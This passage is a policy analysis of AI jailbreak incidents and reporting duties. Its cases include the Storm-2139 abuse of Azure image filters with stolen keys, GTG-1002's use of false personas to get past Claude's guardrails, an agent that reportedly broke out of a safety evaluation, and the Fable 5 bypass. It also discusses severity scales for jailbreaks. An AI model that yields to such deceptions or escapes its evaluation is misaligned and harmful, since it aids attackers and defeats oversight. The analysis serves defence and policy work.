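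It is also unclear how the agent was able to log in. Muncaster writes that the search of generic files enabled the login, but the AEPD lists the search and then the login without saying where the credentials came from. If the attacker gave the agent a password that had already been stolen, the login may have given the model no sign of misuse.

An AI agent can carry out an attack without a human attacker behind it. Markovic notes that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by an agent that had broken out of an internal safety evaluation. The AEPD thinks a third party used the agent as an instrument in the Spanish case, but its evidence so far is the victim's own account, and a victim might struggle to tell a criminal's agent from one that had escaped from a test.

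### What breach forms record about the AI

The GDPR doesn't require organizations to name the attacker's tools in a notification. The Spanish organization evidently told the agency about the AI agent anyway, but another organization could leave it out and still comply.

The AEPD received 518 breach notifications in June 2026, 477 of them through its online form (*Informe brechas junio 2026*, 2026). Four indicated very high severity, and 81 had implications for other countries. The agency's *Informe brechas abril 2026* (2026) also breaks notifications down by region. These figures help the agency see where breaches happen and how severe they are, but not how many attackers used AI.

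Adding a box for AI to the form would help only a little, because victims often wouldn't know whether to tick it. GTG-1002 relied on standard security tools, so a victim's logs would probably have shown the same scanners and password crackers that human intruders use. Several operations per second might suggest automation, but not necessarily AI, since ordinary scripts work that fast too. A regulator's count of ticked boxes would include some wrong guesses and miss many real cases.

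CISA introduced a more detailed incident reporting form on November 9, 2026. It records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider. It also describes the intruder's activity in MITRE ATT&CK terms, so CISA can recognize when reports from different organizations belong to the same campaign. The agency also wanted to cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*.

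The new form might have helped with GTG-1002, whose attacks on different organizations probably had a lot in common. ATT&CK also has a category for attackers who obtain AI tools, so a victim that knew the attackers had used Claude could have reported it in standard terms. But the jailbreak would be easy to misclassify. Anthropic calls the cover story a kind of social engineering of the model, but if a victim ticked "social engineering", CISA would take that to mean someone had tricked the victim's staff.

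ATT&CK's entry on the campaign mentions that the operators used crafted prompts and false personas to get past Claude's guardrails. Its editors could include this because Anthropic had published it. No victim could have supplied it, since the conversations with Claude took place on Anthropic's servers.

Even if every victim had filed a complete and accurate report, regulators would have learned little about the jailbreak. They wouldn't have known which version of the model the group used, whether it refused at first, how many accounts were involved or how long the activity lasted before Anthropic noticed. They also wouldn't have known whether the same deception still worked, which is probably what potential victims most urgently need to know.

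In the Spanish case, the agency may at least know which model the attacker used, since the notification apparently identified it. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the agency could ask the provider what the attacker typed and whether any safeguard intervened. The provider might be able to answer if it still has the conversations and can find the right account. If the attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately, no provider has a record to share.

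## Stolen accounts and bypassed filters used to make abusive images

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' accounts to make images its rules forbid, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The images came from DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft offers to businesses through its Azure OpenAI Service. The people responsible used stolen keys to get into the accounts and then bypassed the image filters, so the case combined an ordinary break-in with something close to a jailbreak. When Microsoft sued, it had to say which law each part had broken.

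### What Storm-2139 did

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access; and users, who made the images.

The stolen items were API keys, which are long strings of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that the service can authorize access and bill the right customer. According to that statement, the group collected credentials left exposed in public sources. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), however, says that nobody knows exactly how the group got all of the keys. Some belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

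Buyers got ready-made software and detailed instructions, so they didn't need to write any code. The service had classifiers that checked both the request and the finished image, and Microsoft alleges that the group's software helped users get around them. It puts the output at thousands of harmful images. By its account, the group would have gone on after September 2024 if Microsoft had not replaced the stolen keys. (Another passage of the complaint has the fraud continuing until at least January 2025, with the word "DATE" still standing where somebody meant to fill in the day.)

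Microsoft filed the suit in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, against ten unnamed people. The judge let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the court papers became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). On February 27, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

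Microsoft has not since announced a judgment, arrest or conviction. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its operations with entries up to June 2026, records arrests and prison sentences in other cases, but only the seizure of domains in this one. The account above is therefore mostly one side's allegations.

### Which claims depend on the stolen keys

When the first complaint became public, Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, presented the suit as an action against people who build tools to bypass AI safeguards. Most of the legal claims are about theft:

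| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Entering its computers without authorization, causing damage and loss | Stolen keys |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | Getting past the controls on its copyrighted software | Stolen keys and bypassed filters |
| DMCA, trafficking | Supplying tools made for that purpose | Stolen keys and bypassed filters |
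| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Making or distributing images whose metadata named Microsoft as the source | The images |
| RICO (organized crime) | Wire fraud and access device fraud by a group | Stolen keys |
| Trespass to chattels | Using its computers without permission | Stolen keys |
| Interference with contracts | Using up money in customers' accounts | Stolen keys |

Three of the users got in with the group's help but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft still accuses them of computer fraud, because that claim requires only unauthorized access and the resulting damage and loss. The loss must reach $5,000 within a year, and Microsoft says the time its staff and lawyers spent on the case brought the loss well above that.

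The bypassed filters matter only under the DMCA, which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is a copyrighted work and that the group reached parts of it they could not otherwise have accessed. As an alternative to actual damages, it seeks $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total.

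One problem with the theory is that the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), issued two months before Microsoft sued, concluded that AI guardrails do not effectively control access. A key controls access because nobody can get in without one, whereas a filter rejects particular requests from customers who are already in and lets through an almost endless variety of others. The Office also doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents anything, because the system processes it like any other prompt. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a U.S. government agency, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would count as circumvention, but that view doesn't help much in cases about images.

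A court could disagree with the Office, which was considering researchers who choose their words cleverly, whereas Microsoft alleges custom software that interfered with the filters' normal operation. But a December 2025 ruling lends some support to the Office's view. A federal judge dismissed a DMCA claim against OpenAI over robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away from their pages. According to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025), the judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The comparison is less apt for a filter that actually blocks requests.

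### Whether a paying customer's jailbreak is computer fraud

Microsoft's strongest claims depend on the stolen keys, because a customer who pays for an account and then jailbreaks the model has permission to use the computers, at least at first.

The customer has certainly broken a contract. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids working around technical limitations, and its code of conduct for AI services forbids sexually explicit content. When *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) appeared, courts had not settled whether breaking such terms could also be a federal crime. The paper discussed *Van Buren v. United States*, a pending Supreme Court case about a police officer who used his valid access to a database to sell information. The court ruled for the officer in 2021. It held that someone who is allowed to use a computer doesn't commit computer fraud merely by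 using it for a bad purpose, but can do so by taking information from parts of it that are off limits.

The paying customer looks much like the officer. A prosecutor could make only a strained argument that the filter puts forbidden images off limits, because the model makes those images on request instead of storing them in a closed part of the computer.

*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) suggests that someone who feeds a model a doctored input might be "transmitting code" that causes damage, which the CFAA also forbids. In the paper's example, an altered image fools a bank's system and the bank loses money. But the statute defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Getting an image generator to produce a forbidden picture may not meet that definition, because the generator works as well afterward as it did before.

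The law on unauthorized access probably applies to jailbreakers only when the jailbreak gives them access to something that belongs to someone else, such as another customer's files. Other laws may still punish making or sharing abusive images.

### The same image made by a thief and by a customer

Suppose two people use the same service to make the same sexual image of an actor who has not consented. One uses a key stolen from an energy company in the EU, and the other uses a jailbreak on a paid account.

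In the first case, the thief has compromised the energy company's key, run up charges in its name and accessed the provider's computers without permission. The company must find out what else the key gave access to. If that included files with personal data, the company may have to report a breach under the GDPR. If the key allowed only image requests, the theft is probably not a personal data breach.

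The energy company also has to consider NIS2, which covers its sector. The theft is arguably an incident under that law because a stranger sent requests that seemed to come from the company, which compromises their authenticity. A few hundred euros in charges would not make the incident significant, but considerable non-material damage to the actor might. The wording of the significance test seems to allow this, although lawmakers probably did not have such a case in mind. The provider would face much the same question.

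In the second case, only a safeguard failed. Nobody broke into an account, took data or disrupted the service. The actor has suffered the same harm, but NIS2 takes account of that harm only once there is an incident, and here there probably isn't one. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that only produces forbidden content, and one abusive image falls far below the thresholds in US state laws on critical safety incidents. So the security and data laws probably don't require anyone to report the customer. The provider can close the account and go to the police if it chooses.

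None of these rules would clearly get a warning to the actor in either case. If the stolen key had exposed customers' data, the energy company might have to notify those customers, but the actor isn't one of them.

A sexual image of a child would be different because US law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know it is on their services. This duty depends on the content, regardless of who paid for the account or how the user got past the filter.

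### China's duty to report illegal content

China applies a content-based duty much more widely under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government agencies issued the measures, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to "the relevant departments in charge". A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activities through the service must take action against that user, such as a warning, account limits or suspension, and must also keep the records and report. A second English translation, in the legal database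 CYRILLA, also includes the duty to report illegal content.

Article 4 forbids obscene content, so under this rule a provider that found the actor's image would have to act and report whether the actor was a thief or a paying customer. It would also have to report if no one had attacked the system and the model had produced the image in answer to an innocent request. The provider's duty doesn't depend on proof of a jailbreak or proof that anybody was hurt.

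Article 14 sets no minimum severity and no deadline in hours, and it doesn't list what a report must contain or identify the departments. Read literally, it would require a report for every illegal answer a provider discovers, and a popular chatbot could produce many of those in a day. How much providers report depends on what the authorities expect in practice, which the text doesn't show.

The reporting duty also depends on the word "discover", so a company that hardly looks has less to report, as with data breaches. The Measures partly counter this by making providers responsible as producers of the content, requiring them to accept complaints from the public, and giving users the right to complain to the authorities. Penalties come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and in serious cases the authorities can suspend the service.

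China also has separate measures for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and set deadlines of a few hours for the more serious incidents. These measures would fit the stolen key better than the customer's jailbreak.

A content-based duty has the drawback of covering whatever the government forbids. Article 4 covers obscenity and the promotion of terrorism, but also content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A user who gets a chatbot to criticize the government might therefore be reported under the same article as one who makes abusive pictures of an actor.

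### Whether developers should report jailbreaks that only produce content

The best argument for requiring providers to report is that often nobody else can. An account's owner may notice the bill when a thief uses a stolen key, but the person shown in an abusive image made by a paying customer may never learn of it, or may learn only after it has spread. The provider may be the only party with a record of who made the image and how.

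The case for reporting is stronger when the abuse is repeated. A single abusive image might be an accident or a test, but Storm-2139 was a business with suppliers and customers. Microsoft also found signs that the group was targeting other AI companies, including a version of the group's tools built for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. If one provider bans such a group and tells no one, the group can continue elsewhere. A shared report would give the next provider a chance to recognize it.

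Providers already have much of what they would need to comply with a reporting law. Microsoft monitors the Azure service for how often harmful content appears in a customer's requests and how severe it is, and employees may review what the system flags. If they confirm that a customer has passed a threshold of abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. It may suspend customers whose abuse is severe or keeps recurring. A law could require providers to report these suspensions, and they would have little extra to detect.

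The first argument against reporting every flagged request is that there would be too many false alarms. The Copyright Office cites a test on 200 requests in which a filter blocked 97 to 99% of the harmful ones, but also 2 to 5% of the harmless ones. At a 2% error rate, a service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 200,000 of them. Newer filters are probably better, but even a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 false alarms a day, and an authority that received them all would learn very little.

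Successful jailbreaks are even harder to count, because a filter can't log what it misses. The provider needs a second check to find them, and that check also makes mistakes. The provider would also have to separate jailbreaks from ordinary filter failures. In another study the Office cites, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content when nobody was attacking them.

Companies also have no agreed line between allowed and forbidden output. If a law told them to report violations of their own policies, a strict company would have to report content that a permissive one allowed. The strict company could report less by relaxing its rules, so the law could discourage strict policies. Requiring reports only of illegal content avoids this problem, but providers would then have to judge what is illegal, which in some countries includes political speech.

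Privacy is a more serious objection than paperwork to a broad duty to find and report jailbreaks. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and a report on a jailbreak may include the conversation. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs on the Azure service for up to 30 days and lets reviewers see only what the system has flagged. Some customers with sensitive data can have the monitoring changed or switched off. A broad reporting duty would make all of these limits harder to keep. Under the Chinese Measures, providers must keep users' inputs confidential (Article 11) but also report illegal use (Article 14).

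The last objection concerns research. Someone studying whether a model can be made to produce abusive images will make repeated attempts, perhaps from several accounts, and may lie to the model about why. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers who probe guardrails may feed an AI false information. This looks much like abuse in the logs. The Copyright Office describes a team that tested jailbreaks on several chatbots but had to limit its work on Baidu's Ernie because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. If each suspension also led to a report to the authorities, fewer people would do such work.

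Researchers in the US have only partial protection. The Copyright Office's view makes a DMCA claim over jailbreak prompts unlikely to succeed, but the Office created no exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that other anti-hacking laws may still apply. Existing protections for security research also may not cover tests for problems such as synthetic intimate images, which aren't clearly security problems. China's Measures exempt institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public, but this doesn't clearly help an outsider who tests a public chatbot.

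These objections are strong against a duty to report every jailbreak, but much weaker against a duty to report only abuse that a person has reviewed and found to be severe or repeated. The number of reports would be manageable, and the provider would already have looked at the conversations. Researchers could explain themselves during the review, as Microsoft's customers usually can. A report on a repeated pattern could leave out users' names and conversations unless the police had lawful grounds to ask for them. Microsoft did something similar in court, where its filings described the scheme at length but left out the images, the prompts used to make them and the celebrities' names.

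## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the suspension of the model

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to keep it from all foreign nationals because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone until July 1. Nobody has publicly shown that the jailbreak harmed anyone or let anyone steal data, so most of the reporting duties discussed so far would not have applied. The government acted because a dangerous capability might have become available to the wrong people, and there was no agreed way to measure how serious that was.

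### From release to suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. One of them, Mythos 5, can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations, for defensive work in a program called Project Glasswing. The other, Fable 5, went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that defeated all of these safeguards could in principle have given any customer the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

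Shortly after the release, a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said Pliny had got past the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but not the separate classifiers. The company also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

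Anthropic used a narrow definition of a jailbreak. A model's trained refusals are a safeguard too, so getting past them would normally count as a jailbreak. The company's better argument was that the answers were harmless.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

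Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for the withdrawal without explaining the threat.

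The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

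On June 26, the Commerce Department let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### What Amazon's researchers got from the model

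Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed public description of Amazon's report. She founded the security firm Luta Security and co-authored the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

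In Anthropic's account, the incident looks slightly less innocent because Fable 5 in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may well be one of Moussouris's test scripts, since trying the attack is a good way to check a repair. An attacker could use the same script against a program that hasn't been repaired.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could also produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any cyber capability unique to Mythos.

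These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. The known and planted flaws may have been too easy to show any difference between Fable 5 and a weaker model. If Fable 5 would also repair much harder code, it might reveal flaws that no other public model could find. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the report's examples, so it can't rule this out.

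### The government's reasons

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The letter cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties.

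The Commerce Department fairly often sends companies private letters of this kind, known as "is-informed" letters, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented and notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

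David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's cyber capabilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

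That argument assumes the bypass opened up the dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic denies. But an administration official also told Axios that other models didn't worry the government in the same way because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could match the outputs in one report, because an attacker who had bypassed a much stronger model's safeguards might get more from it next time.

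There may have been another reason. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan writes that the White House suspected the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House didn't raise the matter when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, the case would be much more like the 2025 espionage campaign than a laboratory finding.

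In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests advanced models. He also said there had been no review by other departments and that none was required. He didn't say whether CAISI had tested Amazon's technique before the letter went out.

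Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, the administration had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Senator Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, CyberScoop reported. Sacks denied any connection with the dispute. Without a published assessment, nobody outside the government can tell whether it had good evidence, so even a justified order looks arbitrary.

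### Amazon's account and the outside reviewer's

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It has said almost nothing about its part in the suspension. A spokesperson said that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. According to Nolan, it is unclear whether the White House asked Amazon to test Fable 5 or Amazon did so on its own initiative.

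When the model returned, Amazon's cloud division commented further in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Amy Herzog, the AWS security chief, wrote that the guardrails were mainly meant to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic strengthen them, and Herzog thought the latest version gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities. In the post, she did not describe the researchers' report or say how serious Amazon had considered it.

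Moussouris disagreed with the government and, to some extent, Anthropic. She didn't consider the finding a bypass, because defenders have to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day. She thought Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defense, and that attackers would still have foreign and downloadable models that US export controls can't restrict.

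Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. Their letter is therefore good evidence of how much defenders valued the model, but not of what the researchers had found.

### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

Moussouris and Anthropic could disagree about whether this was a jailbreak because Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that Anthropic considers harmless. In early July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity request that the classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

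- **Prohibited:** requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that security professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as developing exploits. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways of checking who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction.
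- **Benign:** ordinary work such as debugging. The classifiers should allow it, and any block is probably a mistake.

The safety margin consists of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Classifiers can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic has them block these requests too. A harmful request then has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and knew that this would annoy users.

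A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request falls within the safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behavior. Anthropic usually considers this low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only one thing with it. A universal jailbreak would unblock a whole class of such behaviors. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found one for Fable 5, but it expects that someone eventually will.

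Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in the minor category. That fits the vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find, but it fits the exploit demonstration less well because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use. By that list, the demonstration could count as a narrow harmful jailbreak, though not a very worrying one if Haiku 4.5 could have written the same code. The list classifies requests by type, so it doesn't show how much a particular answer helps an attacker.

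### The cost of the new classifier

Although Anthropic considered the finding minor, it trained a new classifier to stop the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

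The figure applies to one known technique, so we can't use it to estimate how often a new one would succeed. Even with the known technique, an attacker could get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts are easier to notice, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. A single success may also be of no use to the attacker if the answer is vague.

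The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, users get a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic published the block rate but no figure for these false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the blocking is worth the false alarms.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense. Large organizations may qualify for Mythos 5, but most organizations that need help will get the weaker model whenever a request looks suspicious. She also expects other US developers to make their filters too sensitive because they want to avoid export controls of their own.

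Some independent evidence suggests that the safeguards as a whole work well. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while the testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. But the tests measured resistance to chemical, biological and cyber misuse, not how often the models refused legitimate requests from programmers.

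### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of a common standard. Developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

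| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
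| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to a professional hacker but requires a very experienced prompter would score high on the first axis and low on the third.

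The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

People may then raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if the developer cannot quickly stop the technique, or if attackers could combine the technique with another unfixed problem. This rule lets people account for dangers that a formula can miss, and it prevents a developer from lowering a score because it is inconvenient.

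### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 that affected very widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and it had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The attacker would have learned of a way into a huge number of systems that nobody yet knew to protect.

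If the technique worked only on that vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, and the sum might understate the danger. Judgment would help here, because Anthropic's first example of a reason to raise the level is a novel critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell in the same way, the capability gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak therefore falls to level 0, even though the model has done exactly the same thing.

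By the same reasoning, the outputs in Amazon's report would be at level 0, because every model Anthropic tested could match them. The technique might deserve a higher level if it also worked on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anyone using the scale has to decide whether to score what a researcher has demonstrated or what an attacker could probably do with the same method, and this choice could greatly change the result.

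Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, since blocking what anyone can get elsewhere mostly hurts honest users. But as models improve, a behavior can drop to level 0 without becoming less harmful. One developer's carelessness could also lower the scores of jailbreaks in every other developer's models. If a rival's model will write a working attack after $300 worth of effort, a developer could argue that the same output from its own jailbroken model adds little.

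A level can also rise without any change to the model. Suppose a trusted researcher privately reports a powerful technique that is rated level 2, and six months later someone posts it online. Its discoverability goes from the bottom of the axis to the top, which could be enough to move it to level 3. A severity level is therefore not very informative without the date it was assigned.

### Comparison with CVSS

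The obvious model for such a scale is CVSS, the 0-to-10 system on which EchoLeak scored 9.3 and 7.5. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so it doesn't fall when attackers find easier ways in. Log4Shell has kept the maximum score of 10 it received in 2021, while a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell now scores zero on Anthropic's scale. CVSS has separate measures for conditions that change over time, such as whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

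Anthropic's scale combines how much damage a jailbreak could do with how soon that damage might happen. A level 2 could therefore be a powerful technique known to one research team or a modest one that anybody can find. The first needs secrecy and a careful fix, while the second might need a quick fix. To tell which it was dealing with, a government would need the four separate scores as well as the level.

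CVSS rates the severity of a software flaw, but attackers may never exploit a severe flaw. Security specialists later developed EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organization decide what to do about one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws on all three systems for lessons about scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic wants to use a CJS level to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, so the level has to account, to some extent, for both severity and likelihood of exploitation, and help guide the response.

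### Developers grading their own models

Software vendors often assign CVSS scores to flaws in their own products, so self-grading isn't unique to AI. Outsiders can usually check a CVSS score from a description of the flaw, and EchoLeak's two scores show that they can disagree with the vendor. To check a CJS level, however, they would need the technique, the outputs and access to several models for comparison. A developer can hardly publish the technique, because that would make the jailbreak more severe.

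The rule against lowering a score helps only a little, because the developer still chooses the scores on the four axes, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic itself ran the comparison that gave its model's outputs a zero. Its conclusion is plausible, and Moussouris supports it, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in reaching it, since it would get a valuable product back on sale.

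Researchers who report jailbreaks have complained about this for some time. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the experience of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, developers listen, but they dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

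One alternative is to let the government do the grading. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and decide how serious they are. It has its own four axes:

- universality, meaning how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on
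- depth, meaning whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task by an AI agent
- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the resulting content is
- diffusion, meaning how many people can get or reproduce the technique

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task could let an agent carry out an attack, while one that works for a single answer may yield only advice. The CNAS axes also rate already available capabilities low, so the comparison with existing tools does not only serve Anthropic's interests.

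CAISI would be a more credible judge than the developer, since it has no product to sell and can test models from several companies. But the government's handling of Fable 5 shows that official judgments need checks too. A company would have reason to distrust an unexplained official score, and an agency under pressure from the White House might find it hard to call a jailbreak minor. Publishing the score on each axis, but not the jailbreak technique, would help with both problems.

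### Whether anyone has adopted the scale

Anthropic called its July version an early draft and asked for criticism. Amazon welcomed it as a first structure for rating and responding to such problems, but Amazon was one of the companies helping to draft it, so its view was not neutral.

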